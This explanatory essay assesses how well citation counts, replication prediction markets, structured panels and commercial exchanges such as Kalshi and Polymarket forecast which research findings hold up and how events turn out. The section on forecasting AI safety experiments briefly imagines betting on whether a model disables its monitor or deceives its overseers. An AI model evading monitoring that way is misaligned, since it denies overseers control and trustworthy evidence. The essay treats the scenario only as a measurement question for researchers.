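Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect by studying only failures. They compared citations before and after 228 failed replications appeared. Their model predicted an average of 20.8 citations a year after a failure, 14% fewer than the 24.1 it would have predicted without one. The drop grew with time. Other criticism of the same findings may have contributed to it, since papers weren't randomly selected for replication.

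Even if the failed replications caused the whole 14% drop, it is too small to make citation counts useful. A paper with 1.4 times as many citations as another would still have 1.2 times as many after losing 14% of them.

Heavy citation could also help indirectly by attracting people to check a finding, as a wide readership did for *Empire of AI*. But a high citation count doesn't imply that anyone has repeated the work. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 prominent medical studies and found an eligible replication for only 24 of them.

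### Citations and shared code in machine learning

Citations are more likely to track reliability in machine learning, because a researcher who wants to improve on a method often has to run it first and may drop it if it doesn't work. The evidence tends to support this, but most of it concerns whether researchers shared what others need to repeat the work.

The most direct test uses Raff's earlier attempts to rebuild the algorithms in 255 papers from scratch, which succeeded for 63.4% of the papers. The papers Raff could reproduce were cited at a higher rate, as were papers with released code. But Raff chose many of the papers out of personal interest, and one person's failure to reproduce a paper doesn't prove it wrong, which is partly why Raff withheld the titles. Clear writing may also explain some of the relationship, since it makes a method easier to both rebuild and cite.

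Newer studies mostly measure openness. *Position* (2026), which argues for making papers easier to verify, found that papers with public code at five leading conferences averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that more heavily cited healthcare AI papers were more likely to follow reproducible practices. Neither result shows that the cited findings are true. Public code can raise citations because other people use it, even if the paper's main claim is wrong.

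The relationship looks weaker in research that uses machine learning to predict software defects. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) scored papers on how reproducible they appeared and found a rank correlation of 0.24 with citations per year. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the more cited of two papers would have the better score about 58% of the time, almost the same as the 57% for Amazon ratings and laboratory tests. Of 67 papers that linked to material such as code or data, 24 had at least one broken link.

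Looking for the code and data directly is more informative than counting citations. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI studies and dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They tried to reproduce the remaining 22 and succeeded, at least in part, with 11. Because all of the studies were highly cited, the sample can't show whether less cited ones would have done worse, but it does show that a high citation count doesn't guarantee that a study can be reproduced.

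Of the seven studies that shared both code and data, six reproduced, compared with five of the 15 that shared only data. Six of the 11 studies that reproduced had therefore shared code, compared with one of the 11 that did not reproduce, a likelihood ratio of 6. One more failure among the seven would have halved the ratio to 3. Either ratio is still far better than anything the citation studies suggest. Among the studies that shared code, it made no difference whether the code was well documented or complete.

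The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern in social science. SCORE's researchers at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers when the original team had shared data and code, but 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. These are checks of the original analysis, and if the experiment was flawed, rerunning its code can produce the same wrong result every time.

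Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for signs of openness. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this, they estimated that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%.

Coakley and colleagues based their 2024 estimate on the shares of papers with both code and data (64%) and with open data only (about 27%). They multiplied these shares by the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues' study, 86% and 33%, and added the results to get an estimate that is also 64%. But those rates come from only 22 famous studies. Using the low ends of both rates' 95% confidence intervals gives an estimate of 35%, and using the high ends gives 78%. Less famous papers might also have different rates.

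### A celebrated paper that MIT disavowed

Citations also take time to accumulate. In Raff's model, most differences in how papers gather citations did not appear until about two years after publication, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. Readers judging a new AI paper sooner have to rely on faster signals, such as press coverage and praise from well-known researchers. Many of these papers are preprints, which authors post online before peer review.

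One preprint shows how badly those faster signals can fail. In November 2024, an economics doctoral student at MIT posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". According to The Decoder, it described an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams using the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. If true, this would have been important evidence on how much AI can speed up research, which matters for forecasts of AI progress and therefore of AI risk.

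*MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits* reports that two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and that Autor told The Wall Street Journal he was "floored". Nature and The Economist also covered it. In January 2025, however, a computer scientist from outside MIT raised doubts about the paper.

On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor also said that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and noted that the author was no longer at the university. It declined to publish the results of its investigation, citing student privacy law, so the public record doesn't show exactly what was wrong with the data.

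MIT had begun its confidential review in early February, more than three months before the announcement. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official publications that cited the paper during that time: a March 27 report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and an April 1 publication from the European Central Bank. Anyone who took these citations as new support would have been misled, because neither institution had tested the data and the people with the strongest reasons for doubt hadn't yet spoken publicly.

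The paper contained warning signs. It didn't name the company, so outsiders couldn't ask it whether the experiment had taken place. Critics also pointed out that almost every measure of success gave a clear, statistically significant result, which is unusual for data from a real workplace. They thought its account of the materials science showed little expertise, a flaw that economists and journalists would have struggled to notice.

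## Markets and panels that predict which studies replicate

Citation counts are almost useless for predicting whether a social science finding will replicate. People who look at the study and estimate its chance of replicating do noticeably better. Researchers have compared such estimates with the results of actual replications. They collected the estimates through prediction markets, surveys in which each person answers alone, and panels in which small groups discuss a study before answering.

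### How a trade becomes a probability

In a replication market, each contract pays $1 if a new study finds the original result and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating will pay 50 cents for a contract, and buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the price is too high bets against the finding, which pushes the price down. The final price serves as the market's forecast.

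An ordinary market needs a seller for every buyer, and an obscure psychology study may attract only a few dozen traders. Replication markets have therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and changes its price after each purchase. The program follows the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* gives the cost function, which for a yes-or-no question is

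C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No contracts sold so far. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes each trade move the price less. A trader pays C after the trade minus C before it. Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, derive the remaining formulas, including the current price of a Yes contract, e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

Suppose b is 10 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50 cents. A trader who believes 70% buys Yes contracts until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes 8.47 contracts. C rises from 6.93 to 12.04, so the trader pays $5.11, or about 60 cents per contract. If the study replicates, the contracts pay $8.47, a profit of $3.36. If it doesn't replicate, the trader loses the $5.11.

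*Logarithmic market scoring* (2024) proves that a trader's profit depends only on the price before and after the trade. If the study replicates, the profit is b × ln(new price / old price). If it fails, the same formula applies to the price of a No contract. A trader expects to earn the most by moving the price to their own estimate of the probability that the study will replicate, and less by stopping short of it or going past it.

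| Price at which the trader stops | Profit if it replicates | Loss if it fails | Expected profit, given a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | $1.82 | $2.23 | $0.61 |
| 70 cents | $3.36 | $5.11 | $0.82 |
| 80 cents | $4.70 | $9.16 | $0.54 |

The rule therefore rewards honesty, as the Brier score does, and it also rewards private knowledge. A second trader who believes the chance is 70% can't expect to earn anything, because the price already reflects that belief. But a third trader who notices a flaw in the original experiment and puts the chance at 40% can expect to earn $1.92 by moving the price from 70 cents to 40. Repeating a popular opinion earns a trader nothing, whereas on social media it can attract more attention. The sponsor pays for the information and can lose at most $6.93 in this example.

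A market price only approximates the probability that a study will replicate, because traders who dislike risk or run out of money stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, consider interpreting prices as probabilities reasonably robust when traders start with equal sums and make small bets.

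### The first markets and the pooled record

Dreber and colleagues ran the first replication markets, on 44 psychology studies that a large project was going to repeat. Each trader received $100 to bet. Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 29 of the 41 results correctly, or 71%. A survey of the traders beforehand was right 58% of the time. Predicting failure for every study would have been right 61% of the time.

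Three similar projects followed, and Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled all four. About 49% of the 103 findings replicated. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and the surveys 66%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both were too optimistic, with average forecasts of 63% and 61%. The markets made 65% of their total improvement in accuracy in the first hour.

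Low prices were much more informative than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50 cents replicated, compared with about two-thirds of the others. A price below 50 cents had a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favor of failure, while a higher price had a ratio of only about 2 in favor of success. Some of the higher-priced findings that failed to replicate may still have been sound, because two of the four projects used replications that could have missed an effect smaller than the one originally reported.

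Charles Twardy argues on the blog *replication markets* that 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because traders in these one-off markets had no chance to learn from their mistakes. He later led a much larger attempt.

### Betting on studies that nobody may repeat

The SCORE program set out to score the credibility of 3,000 published claims but could run replications for only a small fraction of them. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) explain how Twardy's team, also called Replication Markets, designed its forecasts. Claims arrived in rounds of up to 300, and participants spent one week answering surveys and two weeks trading. According to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), they traded with play money but could win a total of over $100,000 in real money, or about $33 per claim.

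Trading was thin. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, an average of fewer than six per claim. By comparison, the markets that Gordon and colleagues pooled averaged 76 trades each.

Traders also had little reason to study a claim that nobody would test. To solve this, the team canceled the bets on untested claims and increased the payouts on tested ones. If a study has a 5% chance of being selected for testing, its contracts pay 20 times the usual amount when the team selects it. The expected payout is then the same as if researchers repeated every study. This works only if every study has some chance of being selected.

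The team wanted to pay survey participants without waiting a year or more for replication results, so it used surrogate scoring. This method compares each forecast with a stand-in for the true outcome, then corrects for the stand-in's errors. Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, and a forecaster gives a finding a 70% chance of replicating. The forecaster's score is −0.043 if the stand-in indicates success and 0.623 if it indicates failure. If the finding would replicate, the forecaster gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The average is 0.09, the same Brier score the forecast would get if it were compared with the true outcome.

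The team had to estimate the stand-in from the forecasters' own answers, which is a weakness. With enough answers, the method corrects for scattered errors. But if most forecasters misjudge the same kind of finding, the stand-in will probably be wrong too, and the method may reward people for sharing the mistake.

### Panels that discuss and then estimate

SCORE's other human forecasting team, repliCATS, was led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne and used structured discussion. Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

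1. Each member of a small group reads the claim and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the chance that it will replicate, with reasons.
2. The platform shows everyone's estimates and reasons under assumed identities, and the group discusses them.
3. Each member privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The team combines the second set into one forecast, for example by averaging.

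People commit to an answer before they see anyone else's, so the first person to speak can't decide what the others think. The private second round also reduces the pressure to agree. But by then everyone has heard the same arguments, so the estimates are no longer independent.

*repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the team's data, reports that the team collected judgments on 4,000 claims and combined them using 38 methods.

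### Results from 37 replications

*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis about the project, could not compare the forecasts with the replications, which COVID-19 restrictions had delayed. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) later compared both teams' forecasts with 37 high-powered replications.

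Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, so either team's forecasts would rank a finding that replicated above one that didn't about three times in four.

Replication Markets classified 27 of the 37 findings correctly (73%) and repliCATS 25 (68%). A difference of two studies is no reason to prefer one team's method. With only 37 replications, the true accuracy of Replication Markets could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%.

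The Center for Open Science's press release gave higher success rates, 76% and 78%, and attributed them to the "best performing metric". Mody and colleagues had reported a median and a range for each team, presumably because each team had several ways to combine the same answers. The press release's figures match the tops of those ranges, 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and 59% to 78% for repliCATS. The release also lists repliCATS first, so readers would probably match each figure with the wrong team.

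The medians are the fairer summary, because when a team tries dozens of methods on 37 replications, some will do well by luck.

### Pandemic preprints and classic psychology

Marcoci and colleagues tested both approaches on research done in a hurry. They selected 100 claims about human behavior from COVID-19 preprints posted in spring 2020, and analyzed 29 replications with enough statistical power. Nineteen of the 29 succeeded, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66% of the time.

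The panels barely beat that rule, if at all. After discussion, experienced participants (mostly graduate students and researchers) were right 61% of the time and undergraduates 69%. Discussion had slightly lowered the experienced group's accuracy and slightly raised the undergraduates'. Scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods did not predict who forecast well.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, studied famous findings instead. The original articles had a median of 1,039 citations, and 16 of the 28 findings replicated. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the survey. The correlation for prices was close to zero in the first set of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second set of 16, but one would expect such instability with samples this small.

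| | Replications | Always guessing the more common outcome | Market | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| Marcoci and colleagues | 29 | 66% | 69% | 72% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% |

Across all 160 replications, the markets correctly predicted the outcome about 71% of the time and the surveys about 67%, a difference of about one prediction in 25.

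### What the forecasters know

Three clues should help predict whether a study will replicate: how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, how large the study was, and how strong its statistical result was. An example shows why the first two matter. Dreber and colleagues inferred from their market prices that a typical hypothesis in their sample had about a 9% chance of being true before it was tested. Suppose researchers test 1,000 such hypotheses in studies large enough to detect a true effect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. They will find 72 of the 90 true effects and about 46 false ones, so 61% of their positive results will be true. If their studies are so small that they detect only 20% of true effects, that share falls to 28%. If half of the hypotheses were true, 94% of the larger studies' positive results would be true.

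A finding's p-value is the easiest clue to use. It is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value. Based on these rates, a reader who predicted that only findings in the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets.

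Prices did contain some further information, since they correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups. But traders may add little. In the COVID-19 study, Replication Markets set each starting price from the p-value alone: 80 cents for the strongest results, 40 for the middle group and 30 for the weakest. Those starting prices classified 76% of the findings correctly, while the final prices after trading classified 69% correctly. The difference is only two studies, so trading may not have done any harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

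Plausibility alone is a weaker guide. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology whether 27 findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, and those also told the strength of the evidence were right 67% of the time. The study can't isolate the effect of sample size, because measures of statistical strength partly reflect it.

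Forecasters struggle when there is no earlier result to examine. Viganola and colleagues (2021, *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*) used a prediction market and a survey to ask researchers about 22 new tests of social science hypotheses in another DARPA program. Marcoci and colleagues report that both methods were right only half the time. Viganola and colleagues suggest the lack of p-values from earlier studies as one possible reason, though the small sample and an unfamiliar type of analysis may also have contributed.

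### Whether trading beats a good survey

The best statistical evidence for markets over surveys comes from the pooled data, where the average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for survey averages, a statistically significant difference. However, the average gap is a poor way to score probabilities because forecasters can lower it by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes a study has a 70% chance of replicating can expect a gap of 0.42 by reporting 70%, but only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

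Prices were more extreme than survey averages, so this measure favors the market. Gordon and colleagues also replaced each survey average with the share of people who put the chance of replication above 50%, which gives more extreme forecasts. That reduced the survey's gap to 0.39 and removed most of the market's advantage. Chandrashekar and colleagues used the Brier score, which doesn't reward exaggeration, and found 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. The difference was not statistically significant, and both scores are only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

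Market and survey forecasts also tend to be wrong about the same studies. The two correlated at 0.85 in the pooled data, partly because the same people took part in both. Forecasts from the experienced COVID-19 panels still correlated at 0.68 with market prices, even though the panels and markets had different participants. Agreement between a market and a panel is therefore little more evidence than either one alone.

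The comparison between surveys and markets could be biased in either direction because participants always completed the survey first. The survey may have prepared them to trade, and the prospect of trading may have made them take the survey more seriously. Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend randomizing the order. They also doubt that a market's small gain in accuracy is worth its extra cost. For most purposes, a survey of people who have seen the p-value and sample size would be a sensible default.

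### Forecasting whether AI safety experiments replicate

In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed extending replication markets to AI research. They distinguished three questions traders could bet on: whether the original code gives the same result again, whether the method works on different data, and whether the main claim holds with both new code and new data. The first is the easiest to check, but they note that people who rerun someone else's code often have little incentive to report what they find.

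A market needs a much more precise claim than "the model deceives its overseers". *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* explains that markets work best when people can judge the outcome objectively at a set time, and suggests trading on the result of a specific experiment. A contract might pay $1 if a named version of a model disables its monitor in at least 5% of 1,000 runs of the published test, carried out by an independent team. The contract would also need to specify the prompts, the settings and the rule for scoring each transcript. Otherwise, traders would be betting partly on how the judge will interpret the question.

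The social science results may not carry over to AI research. P-values helped forecasters because many original studies were small, but AI researchers can often run a test thousands of times, which leaves less room for chance. The main doubts would then be whether the behavior depends on the exact wording of the prompt and whether the scoring rule separates innocent mistakes from deception. Forecasters can't settle either question from a p-value, so they would need to read transcripts or run small tests themselves. A market would at least pay them for finding something others had missed.

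Replication may be too slow to keep up with AI, even though trading is fast enough. SCORE took about seven years. If an AI company withdraws a model before anyone repeats the test, nobody can settle the contract as written. A market could offer separate contracts on the original model and its successor, since the company may have trained the behavior out of the newer model. Contracts on the original would be safer if they used models whose weights anyone can download and keep.

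Both the bets and the replications also need funding. DARPA funded SCORE, while Chandrashekar and colleagues relied on Swedish foundations to fund the markets. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran their replications as part of courses and theses. Graduate students could do similar work on AI models that are open to the public. For a private model, the company may be the only one able to repeat the test, and it has an interest in the result. Its employees might also know the answer before they trade. Earlier markets addressed a similar problem by barring people from betting on replications they were helping to run.

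Forecasts could make a small replication budget go further. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used market prices to help choose which of 41 studies to repeat. They chose the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Comparing the extremes exaggerates how well prices would separate ordinary studies, but the results show that prices can help identify some findings that are probably safe and others that are doubtful. A funder who could afford to repeat only five of 100 AI safety experiments might do better to choose mostly important ones priced near 50 cents, where a new test would resolve the most uncertainty.

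## Polymarket and Kalshi prices as probabilities

Researchers ran the replication markets with small sums and chose the questions themselves. Far more money passes through commercial exchanges, where people bet on sports, elections, interest rates and occasionally AI. In *The Wisdom of the Crowds*, Lux and Sapozhnikov (2026) estimate that trading on prediction markets reached nearly $64 billion in 2025 and was on pace for $325 billion in 2026.

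Two of the largest exchanges are Kalshi, which holds a US federal license, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. On both, traders deal with each other rather than with an automated market maker. Polymarket claims its prices are probabilities. Kalshi displays its prices as percentages, and CNN and CNBC have made deals to show them to viewers. If the prices are accurate probabilities, contracts priced at 70 cents should pay out about 70% of the time.

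### What a 70-cent price has meant

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before a contract closed, Le fitted the equation

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

If a is 0 and b is 1, the prices are calibrated. A slope b above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. If we set a, which measures a general tilt toward Yes or No, to 0, a price p corresponds to a probability of p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b). With Le's slopes for Kalshi, this formula gives the following estimates for a contract priced at 70 cents.

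| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days before closing | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 77% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 67% | 72% | 69% |

Most prices are reasonably accurate close to the event but tend to understate the favorite's chances further in advance. Political prices understate them at almost every horizon. Averaged over the whole price range, political prices differed from the observed frequencies by about 12 percentage points, compared with about two points or less for every other subject.

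A Princeton senior thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), found a milder version of the same bias in 188,509 Polymarket markets. The overall slope was 1.112, which means a 70-cent price corresponds to a probability of 72%. The thesis also reports that Polymarket's Brier skill score was highest for politics, at 0.565, compared with 0.264 for sports. On the usual definition, a score of 0.565 means the squared error was 56.5% lower than it would have been if every forecast were the base rate.

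Political markets can be both the most skillful and the worst calibrated. A market that prices nearly every eventual winner at 70 cents and nearly every loser at 30 separates them very well, even though its prices are too close to 50 cents.

The number of trades makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Thousands of trades in one contract share one outcome, and related contracts often pay out together. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors were around 50 times larger than if every trade were independent, so 2,500 trades carried about as much information as one independent trade. The political bias also appeared on Polymarket, but both exchanges took bets on many of the same elections. If one party does well almost everywhere, many moderately priced favorites win at once, and their prices look too low even if they were reasonable beforehand.

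These slopes are not a sound basis for correcting AI prices. Le's six subjects don't include AI, and the model predicted poorly when Le tried it on a subject left out of the data. Many claims about AI risk also concern small probabilities over years or decades, but the analysis excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and its longest time category starts at one month.

### Why cheap contracts usually cost too much

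Gamblers have long lost more on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones, a pattern called favorite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found it on Kalshi in 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from no more than ten days before closing. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

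An average loss of 60% on a 5-cent contract means that it pays out about 2% of the time. The price is only three cents too high, and someone who bets against the contract at 95 cents earns just over 3% on average, which helps explain why the error persists. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

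The measured size of the bias depends on how researchers average the contracts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculates the return on Polymarket purchases below 10 cents in three ways from 588 million trades.

| Method of averaging | Return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
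| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An event such as a presidential election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate. If 50 hopeless candidates all lose, the event counts 50 times in the second row and once in the third. Longshots had worse returns in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money. There is therefore more reason to doubt the price of a cheap contract on one of many candidates, or one of many AI companies, than on a standalone question.

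Traders may also bet too often that something will happen. *Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi* (Edelstein, 2026) describes a study by Bartlett and O'Hara of 41.6 million Kalshi trades. On contracts about what one named person or company will do, traders bought Yes about 61% of the time, and Yes won about 32% of the time. These figures alone don't prove that Yes was overpriced, since a contract that costs 30 cents should lose most of the time, but they are a reason for caution about contracts on a particular AI company.

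### A 3-cent price on an event ten years away

For distant events, interest creates a separate problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some disaster happens within ten years, and Yes costs 3 cents. A skeptic who is certain the disaster won't happen can buy No for 97 cents and collect $1 at the end, a profit of about 3.1%, or 0.3% a year. In a safe bond paying 4% a year, the same 97 cents would grow to $1.44.

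The skeptic therefore has no reason to correct the price, even though they consider it three cents too high. At 4% interest, a certain dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so they would buy No only if Yes cost more than 32 cents. Selling early wouldn't help much. If the price of Yes fell from 3 cents to 1 cent within a year, the skeptic would make 2 cents on 97, or about 2.1%, which is less than the bond pays.

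Forgone interest also discourages people from buying Yes. Someone who puts the chance of the disaster at 4% should pay only 2.7 cents for Yes. Someone who puts it at 1% would buy neither Yes nor No while Yes is priced between about 0.7 and 33 cents. A price of 3 cents could therefore come from a few people who enjoy a cheap bet, and remain there because other traders would expect to earn more from interest than from correcting it.

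Fees widen the gap between price and probability. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged traders who accepted an existing offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to the next cent. On 100 No contracts at 97 cents, the fee would have been 21 cents out of a maximum profit of $3. Kalshi's prices were also limited to whole cents from 1 to 99, so they couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

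An exchange could remove much of the problem by paying traders the market rate of interest on their stakes. Even then, the price might not equal the average trader's belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders stake all their wealth on whichever side they prefer. In that model, a price of p is compatible with an average belief anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For a 3-cent price, that is a range from 0.09% to 5.9%. (A contract on human extinction has the further defect that nobody could collect.)

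Locked-up money can't explain the bias in short-lived contracts. Over ten days, 97 cents earns about a tenth of a cent at 4% annual interest, yet Bürgi and colleagues found large losses on cheap contracts over that period. Some Polymarket events let traders use the same collateral for several outcomes, which ties up less money. If the cost of collateral caused the bias, longshot buyers should lose less in those events, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they did not.

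### The 2024 election and what counts as accuracy

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. They report that 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

Much of the gap in accuracy comes from the types of market each exchange offered. Kalshi and especially Polymarket had more niche markets, such as bets on a candidate's exact winning margin or on whether a candidate would say a certain word, and these were the least accurate. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket was no longer significant once Clinton and Huang accounted for market type, though PredictIt remained more accurate than both.

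Jack Such, who leads media relations for Kalshi, told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets" (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*). Such argued that the right measure is calibration, on which Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". The argument for using calibration has some force, because a low count of correct predictions may just mean that the questions were hard. If an exchange prices every favorite at 67 cents and 67% of them win, its prices are perfectly calibrated, even though only 67% of its predictions were correct.

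But calibration isn't sufficient either. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day can be calibrated but uninformative. DL News notes that Clinton and Huang also used Brier scores, which penalize uninformative forecasts too. Kalshi's political prices do badly even on the measure Such prefers, with an average error of 12 points in Le's data.

Clinton replied that he and Huang were more concerned about differences between exchanges than about accuracy. Exchanges priced the same contract differently, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders were responding to the same political news, the prices should have moved together. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices that rose one day tended to fall the next, which suggests that traders had overreacted.

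A contract on Harris and one on Trump should also have cost about $1 together, since one of them was almost certain to win, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't. Fees make tiny gaps unprofitable to exploit, so the number of days doesn't show how serious the mispricing was. Still, when two exchanges give noticeably different probabilities for the same event, a reader has no good reason to trust either figure to within a few points.

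### Interest rates and inflation

Economic data offer a fairer test because professional forecasts exist for the same numbers. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) subtracted the prices of neighboring Kalshi contracts to get a probability for each range of outcomes. For example, if a contract on the Federal Reserve's interest rate ending above 4% costs 40 cents and a contract on the rate ending above 4.25% costs 22 cents, the difference implies an 18% chance that the rate will end between the two levels. They compared the mean and median of these forecasts with standard benchmarks. The table shows the average error in percentage points just before each announcement.

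| | Standard benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The first three rows compare Kalshi with a Bloomberg survey of forecasters, and the last compares it with the futures market. Kalshi roughly matched both, and its advantage on headline inflation was only weakly significant.

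Fortune described the zero in the last row as a "perfect forecast record", but that record depends on one meeting. In September 2024, traders were divided between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's prices favored the half-point cut, which is what happened. Kalshi's median also has an advantage over futures, which give an average of the possible outcomes. A median can match a round number exactly, while an average will miss slightly if traders give any weight to other outcomes, even when the most likely one happens. When Kalshi's average is used instead of its median, its error is the same as that of the futures.

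Diercks and colleagues found Kalshi's forecasts fairly well calibrated, with some signs that prices overstated the chance of high inflation and unemployment. They suggest this reflects a risk premium. People who would suffer from high inflation may pay extra for a contract that pays them when it happens, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Contracts on AI job losses could be overpriced for the same reason.

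### Companies that grade their own forecasts

Kalshi has also published studies of its own accuracy, including one of inflation forecasts that it released in December 2025 when it announced a research arm (Kalshi, 2025). As Angelo (2026) reports in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, the company found that its average error was 40.1% lower than that of the consensus forecast. In Diercks and colleagues' data, Kalshi's advantage was 15% for the mean and 22% for the median. The two studies covered somewhat different periods, so the difference doesn't prove that Kalshi's figure is wrong, but Kalshi benefits from reporting a larger advantage.

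A broader study followed in August 2026. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy*, reports that Kalshi's markets had a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. Semafor's article describes the data as 2.3 million bets, but *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) gives 2.24 million resolved markets, a very different unit. Kalshi is trying to win business from Wall Street firms, and Hoffman writes that it needs accurate prices to do so.

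Low Brier scores are easy to achieve on lopsided questions. If an event has 20 possible winners and someone who knows nothing about them gives each a 5% chance, the average score is 0.0475. Two-thirds of the Kalshi prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range. Hoffman writes that a score of about 0.09 is on par with superforecasters, but that comparison means little unless both scores cover the same questions.

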